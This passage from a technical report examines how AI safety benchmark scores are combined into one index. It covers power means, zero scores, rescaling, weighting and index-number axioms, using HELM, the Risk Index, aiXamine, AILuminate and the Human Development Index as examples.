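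Failure rates need a power above 1, which pulls the mean towards the largest number instead of the smallest. With p = 2, the mean failure rate is 4.26% for A and 2% for B. *A MANUSH or HUMANS Characterisation of the Human Development Index* (Mishra and Nathan, 2018) proposes a measure of this kind for comparing countries, based on how far each country falls short of a perfect score. On the profile 90/90/30, one minus the p = 2 mean of the shortfalls gives 58.8, between the geometric and harmonic results, so it penalises unevenness about as much as they do. It also still works when a score is zero.

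### When one score is zero

Gemini 3.1 Pro's zero on BBQ makes its geometric mean zero, however well it does on HELM's other tests. The harmonic mean would require dividing by zero, so people usually set it to zero as well.

Fleurbaey thinks it can be reasonable for one zero to cancel every other result, provided the zero marks a situation so catastrophic that nothing else matters. Few safety tests have a zero like that. Gemini's zero may come only from answers in the wrong format, and it would be absurd for a formatting fault to cancel its other results.

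The usual fixes are to replace the zero with a small positive number, called a floor, or to add a constant to every score before averaging and subtract it afterwards. Here is how each one changes the geometric means of Gemini and Mistral Large 3, whose worst score is 0.14.

| Repair | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 3 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.551 | Mistral |
| Raise the zero to 0.01 | 0.356 | 0.551 | Mistral |
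| Raise the zero to 0.1 | 0.564 | 0.551 | Gemini |
| Add 0.1 to every score | 0.515 | 0.578 | Mistral |
| Add 1 to every score | 0.651 | 0.638 | Gemini |

The ranking depends on both the size and the type of adjustment for zero scores. A floor of 0.1 gives a different winner from adding 0.1 to every score. The choice of "a very small number" as the floor also matters, because each tenfold cut in it lowers Gemini's result by 37%.

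A publisher who adds a constant to get rid of zeros also changes how far a strong result can offset a weak one. On the profile 90/90/30, the geometric mean is 62.4 with no constant, 63.7 with a constant of 10 and 67.4 with a constant of 100. As the constant grows, the result approaches the arithmetic mean of 70.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ran into the same difficulty with an index of gender inequality that uses geometric means. It recorded countries with no women in parliament as having 0.1%, explaining that women there do have some political influence. In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Anand (2018) asks why UNDP chose 0.1% and not 0.01%, and points out that if other kinds of influence count, UNDP should measure them in every country.

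A constant is easier to defend when it stands for something. Fleurbaey would add a constant to years of schooling because almost everyone learns a good deal from their family, and people who can't read may still lead rich lives. Someone still has to estimate how many years of schooling this learning is worth.

A third option is to convert each safe rate s to its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), average the results and convert back. Switching between safe and failure rates only changes the sign of each log-odds, so this average ranks models the same way whichever rate is used. The ranking can still be wrong, however. In the example with models A and B, A's combined failure rate is 1.76% by this method and B's is 2%, so A looks safer even though it fails more often.

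Perfect scores are also a problem for log-odds, which are infinite at 1 as well as at 0. Five of the eight models in the HELM table have at least one result of 1.00 or 0.00. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each test. A perfect result then has log-odds of 5.3 on a test with 100 prompts and 7.6 on one with 1,000, so it counts for more on the longer test. This is defensible because a longer test gives stronger evidence, but it mixes how safe the model is with how sure one can be of its safety.

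A power mean with an exponent p between 0 and 1 avoids these repairs. A zero score lowers the mean but doesn't make it zero. With p = 1/2, the profile 90/90/30 gets 66.4, Gemini gets 0.56 and Mistral gets 0.62. One still has to choose p, but that choice explicitly sets how far a strong result can offset a weak one.

### The Human Development Index

Economists have argued about a similar choice since 2010. UNDP's Human Development Index (HDI) combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income per person. It rescales each to a range of 0 to 1 using fixed bounds, first taking the logarithm of income because extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. In 2010, UNDP switched from the arithmetic mean of the three to the geometric mean. It said it wanted to stop a strong result in one dimension from fully offsetting a weak one in another.

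In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, objected to the resulting trade-offs. The ratio of two components' marginal weights gives the amount of one that offsets the loss of a unit of the other. Ravallion calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's index score unchanged if it lost a year of life expectancy. The amount was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest figure was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's average income was only 460 times the poorest's.

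The formula shows where the 51 cents comes from. Let Y be income per person, L life expectancy, and Ymin and Lmin the lower bounds at which the index counts each as zero. Under the geometric mean, the income that offsets a year of life is

Y × ln(Y/Ymin) / (L − Lmin)

Zimbabwe's income was $176, just above the lower bound of $163, so its logarithmic income score was only about 0.01. This gave income an enormous marginal weight. Under the arithmetic mean with the same bounds, a year of life would have been worth about $18, which is still very little but 35 times its value under the geometric mean. Lowering the bound to $100 would have multiplied the geometric-mean value by about seven. The trade-off therefore depends heavily on the lower bound UNDP chose.

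The same calculation can be done for a set of safety tests. GLM 5.1 scores 0.46 on XSTest, which also penalises over-refusal, and 0.80 on HarmBench. Under the harmonic mean, raising its XSTest score to 0.47 would offset a fall on HarmBench to 0.77. Four or five more correct replies on XSTest would therefore make up for helping with about 11 more harmful requests. For Qwen3.6 Max, which scores 0.97 and 0.99 on these tests, a one-point gain on either test would offset a loss of about one point on the other. A publisher should use the harmonic mean on this pair of tests only if they would defend the trade-off it implies for GLM.

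Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, replied to an early version of the criticism in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that the trade-offs are not values, because the HDI measures people's capabilities, meaning what their circumstances allow them to do and be, rather than their welfare. On this reading, the huge gap between countries shows only that extra income adds very little to capabilities where people are already rich. In a longer version, Rodríguez defended limited compensation by arguing that a country hit by an HIV epidemic ought to put more emphasis on health than before, whereas an arithmetic mean gives health the same weight whatever has happened.

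In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion answered that UNDP can't dismiss trade-offs as irrelevant while changing the formula to alter them. He agreed that the old index allowed too much compensation, but said other formulas could limit it with less objectionable results. He favoured one proposed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. But according to *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings of countries.

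Ravallion's argument is stronger. Calling the result an index of capabilities doesn't remove the trade-off, because a Zimbabwean policy that shortened everyone's life by a year and raised income by 52 cents per person would still have raised the country's score. But Rodríguez is right that trade-offs must differ between countries if weak dimensions are to count for more. The valid objection is that the trade-offs became so extreme near an arbitrary zero.

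Anand wants UNDP to go back to the arithmetic mean because he thinks an extra year of life should count the same in every country. Under the geometric mean, an extra year adds less to the score of a country with low income and little schooling. Fleurbaey replies that anyone would rather spend an extra year in good conditions than in bad ones, so it makes sense for the year to add more where people are better off. He considers helping the worse-off first a separate matter, which he would settle when comparing countries rather than within each country's score.

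In *Human Development Index*, Mondal, Mookherjee and Pattanayek (2024) again question the switch to the geometric mean. The International Science Council's *Rethinking measurement of Human Development* (2025), produced in a joint project with UNDP, examines whether the index as a whole still reflects the world it describes.

How far one safety score should offset another depends largely on whether both results affect the same person. Fleurbaey's argument works because the person who lives the extra year also has the income and education to enjoy it. Safety and usefulness are often related in this way, since someone whose harmless questions all get refused gains little from the model's caution, and this is a reason to limit how far one can offset the other. A stereotyped answer and a bomb recipe usually harm different people, and the damage from one doesn't depend on how the model scores on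 the other. For failures like these, Anand's position is more persuasive, and an arithmetic mean weighted by the harm each failure does is easier to defend.

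## Putting unlike tests on one scale, and the weights this sets

To weight an average by harm, someone has to say how much harm a point on each test represents. Publishers rarely do. Most convert every test to a scale from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 and take the plain average. This conversion sets weights even when nobody has chosen any, because it determines how many points on one test make up for a point on another.

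### Five ways to rescale a test

The standard guide to building indices of this kind is a handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The table below lists the usual methods. Here x is a model's score on a test where higher is safer, and the last column assumes that the publisher then takes the arithmetic mean of the rescaled scores.

| Method | Formula | What it assumes | Can a third model reverse the order of two others? |
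|---|---|---|---|
| Raw percentage | x/100 | A percentage point is worth the same on every test | No |
| Minimum-maximum | (x − lowest)/(highest − lowest), over the listed models | The gap between the best and worst listed models is worth the same on every test | Yes |
| Fixed goalposts | (x − L)/(U − L), with L and U set in advance | The distance from L to U is worth the same on every test | No |
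| Z-score | (x − mean)/(standard deviation), over the listed models | A typical difference between listed models is worth the same on every test | Yes |
| Ratio to a reference | x/r, where r is the reference model's score | Doing 10% better than the reference is worth the same on every test | Only if it becomes the reference |

The United Nations' Human Development Index uses fixed goalposts. These keep a comparison between two models stable, but someone has to justify them, and the choice can change which model scores higher. For example, a model that refuses everything scores 0.44 on HELM's XSTest, so 0.44 is a reasonable lower goalpost. Raising the goalpost from 0 to 0.44 makes each hundredth of a point on XSTest count 1.8 times as much. GLM 5.1 starts slightly ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on the mean of HELM's five tests, with both at about 0.81, but the change lowers GLM's mean to 0.73 and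 DeepSeek's only to 0.79.

The arithmetic mean of several ratios to a reference can rank models differently when the reference changes. The next section deals with this problem.

### A reversal under minimum-maximum scaling

Suppose a leaderboard lists only GLM and DeepSeek, and then adds Mistral Large 3.

| Test | GLM | DeepSeek | Mistral | GLM, two listed | DeepSeek, two listed | GLM, three listed | DeepSeek, three listed |
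|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BBQ | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Mean | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

With only two models on the list, the better one on each test gets 1 and the worse one gets 0, so the method only counts wins. GLM beats DeepSeek three tests to two, winning one of them by a hundredth of a point. When Mistral is added, it scores lowest on those three tests, which makes DeepSeek's losses much smaller on the scale while its wins stay almost as large. DeepSeek goes from 0.20 behind GLM to 0.17 ahead, although neither model has changed.

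Z-scores produce the same reversal. GLM leads DeepSeek 0.20 to −0.20 when only those two models are compared, but DeepSeek leads GLM 0.48 to 0.10 when a third model is added.

This happens because minimum-maximum scaling divides the raw gap between two models on a test by the range of scores on that test. A new model therefore changes the scaled gaps between existing models only if it extends the range on some tests, which lowers the weight of those tests for every model.

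### Where the zero goes

Minimum-maximum scaling also gives a score of zero to the worst listed model on each test. If the publisher then takes a geometric mean, any model that comes last on even one test, however narrowly, gets zero overall. In the three-model example, every model except DeepSeek, which never comes last, would score zero.

Fixed goalposts avoid this extreme result, but the geometric mean still depends on where the lower goalpost is set. On BBQ and XSTest alone, GLM scores 1.00 and 0.46, and DeepSeek scores 0.49 and 0.90.

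| Lower goalpost for both tests | Geometric mean, GLM | Geometric mean, DeepSeek | Arithmetic mean, GLM | Arithmetic mean, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The top model under the geometric mean changes, and rounding in the published scores is too small to explain the change. The top model under the arithmetic mean can't change here, because both tests have the same goalposts and every model's mean therefore goes through the same formula. A publisher who chose the geometric mean because its rankings don't depend on the tests' units loses that advantage by subtracting a minimum before averaging.

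### The Risk Index and the influence of spread

The Center for AI Safety uses raw scores in its Risk Index, so a new model can't reverse the order of two old ones. The six tests were the same at the launch and in the most recent full set of results, from May 2026, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Lower is safer on all six:

- Agent Red Teaming measures how vulnerable AI agents are to misuse and to instructions hidden in what they read.
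- The Virology Capabilities Test's refusal set consists of hazardous expert questions that a model should decline.
- Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions. The index uses only the miscalibration score, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy.
- MASK measures how readily a model lies under pressure.
- Machiavelli measures deception in text-based games.
- TextQuests Harm measures wanton harm in text adventures.

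Each test has one-sixth of the nominal weight, but its influence on the ranking depends on how widely the models' scores on it vary. If every model scored 55 on a test, that test would add the same amount to every average and not affect the ranking. The table covers the seven models with results on all six tests. The last column shows each test's share of the variance in the six-test total, calculated as the test's covariance with the total divided by the total's variance.

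| Test | Lowest and highest score | Standard deviation | Nominal weight | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology refusal | 42.3 to 100 | 24.6 | 17% | 30% |
| Agent Red Teaming | 41.5 to 90.9 | 19.9 | 17% | 23% |
| Miscalibration | 28.1 to 80.5 | 15.3 | 17% | 22% |
| MASK | 9.9 to 58.6 | 18.5 | 17% | 19% |
| Machiavelli | 52.0 to 66.1 | 4.2 | 17% | 4% |
| TextQuests Harm | 3.9 to 26.2 | 6.8 | 17% | 1% |

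The two game-based tests together have a third of the nominal weight but explain less than 6% of the variation. Differences in spread account for only part of this gap. TextQuests varies more than Machiavelli but has a smaller share because its results barely correlate with those of the other tests.

Claude Opus 4.7 leads the index with 34.8 (lower is better), and GPT-5.5 is next with 42.3. Nearly all of that gap comes from the virology questions, where Claude scores 42.3 and GPT-5.5 scores 84.0. Without them, the averages would be 33.3 and 33.9. A reader who cares most about biological weapons may be happy for virology to have this much influence, but the description "average of six tests" doesn't make that influence clear.

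Rescaling would give the tests more equal influence. All seven models on this list would keep their ranks under both minimum-maximum scaling and z-scores, but some leads would shrink. GPT-5.5 is 4.8 points safer than Grok 4.3 in the published index, where the seven averages run from 34.8 to 69.3. With z-scores, it would lead by only 0.05, and the averages would run from −0.87 to 1.22.

Rescaling would make the ranking of two models depend on which others are included. With only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Mistral Large 3, minimum-maximum scaling gives Gemini 0.26 and GLM 0.28, which makes Gemini slightly safer because lower is better. Adding Grok reverses their order, with GLM at 0.49 and Gemini at 0.51. The main cause is Grok's exceptionally low score of 3.9 on TextQuests, which widens the range on that test from 3.2 points to 18.1 and so makes GLM's poor result there matter less.

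Equalising the spread isn't neutral either. When models barely differ on a test, much of the difference may be noise, and z-scores magnify it. Raw scores are better if a point means roughly the same on each test. That is hard to believe of the Risk Index, where one point less overconfidence about academic questions offsets one point more compliance with hazardous virology questions. The Center could defend this trade-off as its view of the relative dangers, but the fact that both tests use the same range doesn't justify it.

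### Weighting by prompt, by test or by domain

An average can weight each prompt, each test or each domain (a group of tests on the same concern) equally. HELM weights each test equally. For a domain average, one could group HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team as harmful requests and treat bias and over-refusal as the other two domains.

| | By prompt | By test | By domain |
|---|---|---|---|
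| Weight of harmful requests | 51% | 60% | 33% |
| Weight of BBQ (bias) | 34% | 20% | 33% |
| Weight of XSTest (over-refusal) | 15% | 20% | 33% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

GLM beats Grok when each prompt counts equally, because BBQ has so many prompts, but loses when each test or domain does.

Prompt counts mostly reflect how easily someone could write or generate more questions. They help in judging how precise a score is, but they are a poor guide to how much the topic matters. Domain weights are closer to a deliberate choice, although someone still has to draw the boundaries between domains. XSTest, for instance, contains 200 unsafe prompts, so part of it could reasonably count under harmful requests.

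### aiXamine's common scale

aiXamine, a testing platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, averages by domain. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, describe 46 tests in nine groups, which they call services. The score for a service is the mean of its tests, and the overall score is the mean of the nine services.

Averaging by prompt would make little sense here, because a single gender-bias test has 103,854 prompts, almost half of the total. Averaging by service also weights tests unevenly. Nine tests of safety alignment share one-ninth of the weight, so each counts one-ninth as much as a single test of out-of-distribution robustness, which checks how well a model copes with typos or Shakespearean English and gets a full ninth.

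Deniz and colleagues map every measure to the range from 0 to 1 so that differences in units won't distort the average. Most tests already report a share of acceptable responses. Two need conversion:

- One fairness test measures how strongly a model's predictions about people's income depend on traits such as gender or race. It uses Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and reports 1 − V so that higher is better.
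- One privacy test measures how well a model's judgements agree with people's, using a correlation r that runs from −1 to 1. It reports (r + 1)/2.

Cramér's V is a sensible choice because, unlike the chi-squared statistic it comes from, it doesn't grow with sample size. But scores with the same range can still have different units. A model whose privacy judgements are uncorrelated with people's gets 0.5, while a model that gets every answer wrong on an accuracy test gets 0. Converting the correlation also halves its influence, since an improvement of 0.10 in r adds only 0.05 to the score.

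The spread of scores also differs greatly between services. Among the 20 highest-ranked models, jailbreak robustness ranges from 47.4 to 99.5, but out-of-distribution robustness ranges only from 82.4 to 91.6. This difference affects the top of the ranking. The model listed as GPT-5 (actually the smaller GPT-5 mini) scores 81.8 overall, against 78.0 for the older GPT-4o. Its jailbreak score is 38.8 points higher, but its scores on the other eight services add up to about 4 points less than GPT-4o's, mostly because it does far worse on privacy.

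aiXamine is unusually open about the effect of weights. Deniz and colleagues drew up six sets, each for a different kind of user, and re-ranked the 15 best models. GPT-5 mini came first with equal weights, for coding assistants and for content moderation. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first for healthcare, Gemini 3 Flash for customer service and GPT-4o for research. GPT-4o fell to 14th for coding assistants. On average, switching from one set to another reversed 27% of the pairs.

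They also drew 10,000 sets of weights at random. Eight different models came first at least once, but in 82% of the draws the winner was one of the four that lead under equal weights. The rough division into stronger and weaker models holds up fairly well, but the order near the top depends on the weights a user chooses. Deniz and colleagues last tested the proprietary models in late 2025, so the general pattern is now more useful than the names of the leading models.

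### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, avoids many of these problems by judging every response the same way, as either violating its rules or not (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). The prompts cover 12 hazards, from violent crime to defamation, and a system's score S is the percentage of its responses that violate the rules. Dividing S by the score of a reference system gives the ratio S*, which determines most of the grades.

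| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* is at most 0.5 |
| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* is at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more |

MLCommons still listed version 1.0 of the safety test, which uses this scale, in mid-2026. It has also released a draft jailbreak test that measures how much worse a system does under attack.

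The overall grade pools all responses, so each prompt has equal weight. The suppliers spread the official test's roughly 12,000 prompts evenly over the hazards, about 1,000 for each, so the hazards also have nearly equal weight. A failure on defamation therefore counts as much as a failure on child sexual exploitation.

AILuminate's reference is the worse score of the two best systems that have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, so at least two small open systems always earn a Good or better. A new system can therefore change other systems' grades, though not their order. Suppose the two best small systems have violation rates of 0.6% and 1.0%, which makes 1.0% the reference. A large commercial system with a rate of 1.2% has a ratio of 1.2 and gets a Good. If someone then releases a small open system with a rate of 0.5%, the reference falls to 0.6%, and the commercial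 system's ratio rises to 2.0, which lowers its grade to Fair even though the system hasn't changed. Ghosh and colleagues intend this because they want expectations to rise as the technology improves. A buyer comparing grades from different years needs to know the reference for each year.

AILuminate also grades each hazard separately, against whichever of the two reference systems does worse on that hazard. A system can therefore get a better grade on every hazard than it gets overall. Suppose one reference system fails 2% of the time on hate and 4% on privacy, and the other does the opposite. The reference rate is then 4% on each hazard but 3% overall. A system that fails 4.8% of the time on both hazards gets a Good on each, at 1.2 times the reference, but a Fair overall, at 1.6 times.

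Errors by the automatic judges also affect the ratios. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, which makes them flag many acceptable responses by mistake. They argue that dividing by the reference largely cancels this bias. That would be true if the errors multiplied every system's violation rate by the same factor, but false alarms mostly add roughly the same amount to each rate. Suppose the judges catch every violation and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable responses. A system's true rate of 1.0% then appears as 2.0%, and a reference's true rate of 0.5% appears as 1.5%. The ratio drops from 2.0 to 1.3, which changes the system's grade from Fair to Good.

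Dividing by a reference doesn't help with the absolute threshold for Excellent. A rate of 0.1% allows only 12 violations in 12,000 responses, and only one within any single hazard category. If judges wrongly flag 1% of safe responses, even a perfect system would have a measured violation rate of 1%, ten times the threshold. The threshold is still a useful complement to the ratios because it doesn't get easier to reach if the whole field is unsafe, but it needs far more accurate judges.

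### Duplicated tests

A publisher can keep the same formula and still change the weights by adding a test that resembles an existing one. A fourth test of harmful requests in HELM would lower the weight of bias from a fifth to a sixth, even if it added no new information. Leaving out similar tests would avoid this but discard evidence, since two tests of the same trait measure it more reliably than one.

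Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, keep the extra tests and make them share weight. They compare written descriptions of the tests, using a language model to turn each description into a point in space, and give test i a weight proportional to

1 / Σⱼ k(dᵢⱼ), where k(d) = exp(−d²/2h²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the descriptions of tests i and j, and h sets how close two tests must be to count as similar. The similarity k is 1 for identical descriptions and close to 0 for distant ones. The sum includes the test itself, so a test with no neighbours has a weight of about 1 before the weights are scaled to a fixed total. A test and four exact copies get 1/5 each and together count as one test. Two tests with a similarity of 0.5 get 1/1.5 each, or 1.33 together.

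Lin and Lin tried this on 148 tests, using scores that developers had reported for 354 model versions. Only 10% of the possible scores were available. Because the tests differed in difficulty, they first estimated each model's ability with a latent-trait model, which a later section explains. Then they added four copies of one test at a time and counted how many places the models moved in the ranking on average.

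| Method | Average places moved |
|---|---|
| Plain average of z-scores | 5.9 |
| Estimated ability, equal weights | 1.9 |
| Estimated ability, shared weights | 0.6 |

Sharing weight cut the movement by about two-thirds compared with equal weights, but one model still moved 44 places. Rewording the copies' descriptions raised the average only to about 1.0.

Shared weights did worse than equal weights when few models had results on the copies. When each copy covered a quarter of the models that had taken the original, the average movement was 0.76 places with shared weights and 0.68 with equal ones. A test and its four copies each have a weight of 1/5, so the trait counts fully for a model with results on all five but only a fifth as much for a model that took only the original. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating the weights separately for each model from the tests it had taken, which reduced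 the average movement to 0.15 places.

This is good evidence that shared weights protect a ranking from padding, but not that they measure ability better. When Lin and Lin used the rankings to predict results on held-out tests, shared weights did about as well as equal ones. They also found no clear sign that tests with similar descriptions produce similar errors, so a similar description doesn't prove that two tests are redundant.

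### Weights that resist clones

In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) study which rules for sharing weight among tests are possible. They treat tests as points and call tests that are very close together clones. A rule must give every test some weight, tests in symmetrical positions equal weight, and near-clones nearly equal weight. Small changes to the tests must change the weights only slightly, and adding a clone must leave the weights of distant tests almost unchanged.

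A stronger requirement would be to divide a cluster's weight among its members as if each group of clones were a single test, but Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that this conflicts with treating near-clones alike. For example, if one test is far from three others that are close together, the cluster of three should get half the weight. If its tests are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as one test within the cluster, so they get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4. As the whole cluster shrinks towards a single point, its three tests become practically identical, but one still has twice the weight of each of the others.

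The earlier constructions required tests to be points in Euclidean space. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the approach to any measure of distance. Its simplest method picks a distance threshold and links every pair of tests closer than that. Tests with exactly the same links (counting each test as linked to itself) form a class. Every class gets the same weight, split equally among its members. The method then averages each test's weight over all thresholds up to a chosen limit.

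Suppose the limit is 1, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests are 0.2 apart, and BBQ is more than 1 away from both. For thresholds below 0.2, no tests are linked and each gets a weight of 1/3. For higher thresholds, the two harmful-request tests form one class and share half the weight, and BBQ gets the other half. Averaging over the thresholds gives BBQ 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 1/2, or 0.47, and the other two 0.27 each. If there were ten harmful-request tests, all within 0.2 of one another, BBQ would still get at least 0.40, compared with 0.09 under equal weights. Berriaud and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind, which depends on the distance between the near-copies but not on their number.

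These guarantees hold for any distance the publisher chooses, and neither paper specifies how to choose it. HELM's three tests of harmful requests show why the choice is difficult. Their descriptions are similar. If they were perfect clones, sharing weight would give the domain averages above, and if they were unrelated, it would give HELM's published averages. But DeepSeek scores 0.68 on HarmBench and 0.98 on the other two, and Mistral scores 0.47 on HarmBench and 0.91 and 0.90 on the others. HarmBench evidently detects weaknesses that the others miss, which is a reason to let it keep more of its weight than its description alone would justify.

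## Index-number axioms and comparisons with a reference model

Dividing each of a model's sub-scores by the reference model's gives a set of ratios, which then have to be combined into one number. Economists have worked on this problem since the eighteenth century, because a price index also combines many ratios. To measure inflation, a statistical office divides this year's prices of bread, shoes and haircuts by last year's and takes some kind of average of the results. In an AI safety index, tests replace goods, models replace years, and failure rates replace prices. An index of 1.10 means that a model's failure rates are on average 10% higher than the reference model's, using whichever type of average the formula specifies.

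### Three indices and three answers

Suppose model M fails 1% of the time in one hazard area and 4% in another, while model N fails 2% of the time in both. With M as the reference, N's failure-rate ratios are 2 and 0.5. *Elementary Indexes* (Diewert 2020) describes the formulas that statistical offices use when they know the prices of goods but not how much people bought. The three best known are below, where xᵢ is a model's failure rate on test i and rᵢ is the reference model's.

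- Carli index (1764), the arithmetic mean of the ratios: (x₁/r₁ + … + xₙ/rₙ)/n = (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25
- Jevons index (1865), the geometric mean of the ratios: (x₁/r₁ × … × xₙ/rₙ)^(1/n) = √(2 × 0.5) = 1.00
- Dutot index (1738), the ratio of the mean rates: (x₁ + … + xₙ)/(r₁ + … + rₙ) = 4/5 = 0.80

So N's failure rates are 25% higher than M's, the same, or 20% lower.

If N is the reference instead, M's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so its Carli index is also 1.25, and each model looks 25% worse than the other. The Jevons index is still 1.00. The Dutot index becomes 1.25, which agrees with the earlier 0.80 because 1/0.80 = 1.25.

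In HELM's results, one minus the published score on HarmBench and Anthropic Red Team is 0.09 and 0.11 for Grok 4.3, and 0.32 and 0.02 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's Carli index is 1.87 with Grok as the reference, and Grok's is 2.89 with DeepSeek as the reference. Rounding in the scores can't bring either index below 1.7. Each developer could therefore report, with correct arithmetic, that the other's model fails far more often on average.

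The Carli index always errs in this direction. M's index relative to N is one divided by the harmonic mean of N's ratios to M, and a harmonic mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean. The two Carli indices therefore multiply to more than 1 unless all the ratios are equal. This bias favors a developer that reports rivals' failure rates relative to its own model's.

The Carli index's upward bias grows as the ratios differ more. Diewert shows that the Carli index exceeds the Jevons index by roughly the variance of the ratios divided by twice their mean. For N and M this gives 0.225, close to the true gap of 0.25. The bias is very small for safe rates because their ratios are all near 1. N's Carli index is 1.005 relative to M, and M's is 0.995 relative to N, so the two comparisons are almost exactly consistent.

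### How the reference sets the weights

As long as the reference stays the same, the Carli index is a weighted sum of failure rates, with weights proportional to 1/rᵢ, so the tests on which the reference model does best count most. With M as the reference, a percentage point in the first area counts as much as four points in the second, while with N it counts the same in both.

Such weights can make sense if the reference is a standard rather than a model. Suppose a regulator allows failure rates of 1% in the first area and 4% in the second because failures in the first do four times the harm. The Carli index then averages the ratios of a model's failure rates to the allowed rates, and nobody needs to reverse the comparison. But when the reference is a competing model, its failure rates don't show how much each kind of failure matters.

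The Dutot index is also a weighted average of the ratios, with weights proportional to the reference's failure rates, which here gives 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.80. The weights cancel the division by those failure rates, so a percentage point counts the same in both areas whichever model is the reference.

### Six axioms

Economists compare index formulas by listing properties that a good one should have. They call these properties tests or axioms, and this report uses "axioms" to avoid confusion with safety tests. The American economist Irving Fisher made the approach famous in *The Making of Index Numbers* (1922), but most of the axioms are older. Diewert (1993), in *The Early History of Price Index Research*, traces the identity axiom to Étienne Laspeyres in 1871, circularity to Harald Westergaard in 1890, and reversal and independence of units to Nicolaas Pierson in 1896.

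Let P(r, x) be the index of a model with failure rates x relative to a reference model with failure rates r, where all the rates are positive.

| Axiom | Formula | Carli | Jevons | Dutot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | P(r, r) = 1 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Proportionality | P(r, λx) = λP(r, x) for any λ > 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Monotonicity | P(r, x) rises if any xᵢ rises | Passes | Passes | Passes |
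| Independence of units | P(r, x) stays the same if rᵢ and xᵢ are both multiplied by aᵢ > 0 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Reversal | P(r, x) × P(x, r) = 1 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Circularity | P(r, x) × P(x, y) = P(r, y) | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The Dutot index fails the units axiom because it adds the failure rates before dividing. If a publisher counted failures per hundred prompts in the first area but per thousand in the second, M would have rates of 1 and 40, and N would have rates of 2 and 20. The index would then be 22/41, or 0.54, instead of 0.80.

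Circularity means that comparing two models through a third gives the same answer as comparing them directly. Suppose model L fails 4% of the time in the first area and 1% in the second. The Carli index is 1.25 from M to N and again from N to L, so comparing M with L through N gives 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56. The direct comparison has ratios of 4 and 0.25, which average 2.125. The Jevons and Dutot indices from M to L are both 1.00, whether calculated directly or through N.

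Diewert's own list has twelve axioms, and the Jevons index passes them all, but one of them suits prices better than failure rates. The price-bouncing test requires the index to stay the same if shops swap prices with each other, which is sensible when the shops sell the same loaf. L has M's two failure rates in the opposite order, so the test requires an index of 1.00 between them. But if the first area is chemical weapons and the second is rude limericks, a model that goes from M's rates to L's has become much more dangerous.

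Fisher also repaired indexes that fail reversal by taking the geometric mean of the forward index and the inverse of the backward one. For N relative to M, this gives √(1.25 × 0.80) = 1.00. With two tests, the repaired Carli index always equals the Jevons index, and with more tests it is usually close. The repaired index passes reversal but still fails circularity.

### Britain's Retail Prices Index

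The failure of the Carli index had official consequences in Britain, where the Retail Prices Index (RPI) uses it for part of its basket. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2018) illustrates the problem with two products. One goes from £10 to £12.50 and back to £10. The other goes from £20 to £10 and back to £20. The Carli index is 0.875 for the first step and 1.40 for the second. Multiplying these gives an overall rise of about 23%, even though both prices end where they started. The Jevons index returns to 1.00.

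A developer could make the same mistake by comparing each release with the previous one. If it replaced M with N and then went back to M, the linked Carli index would be 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56, and the failure rates of an unchanged model would appear to have risen by 56%.

ONS estimates that using the Carli index instead of the Jevons adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to measured inflation. The effect grew when ONS changed how it collected clothing prices in 2010. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *ONS methodological developments on consumer prices* estimates the effect at around 0.5 points before 2010 and 0.9 in 2012. For about 20 items of clothing, the Carli index at least doubled between 2010 and 2018, while the typical price rose by about 50% at most.

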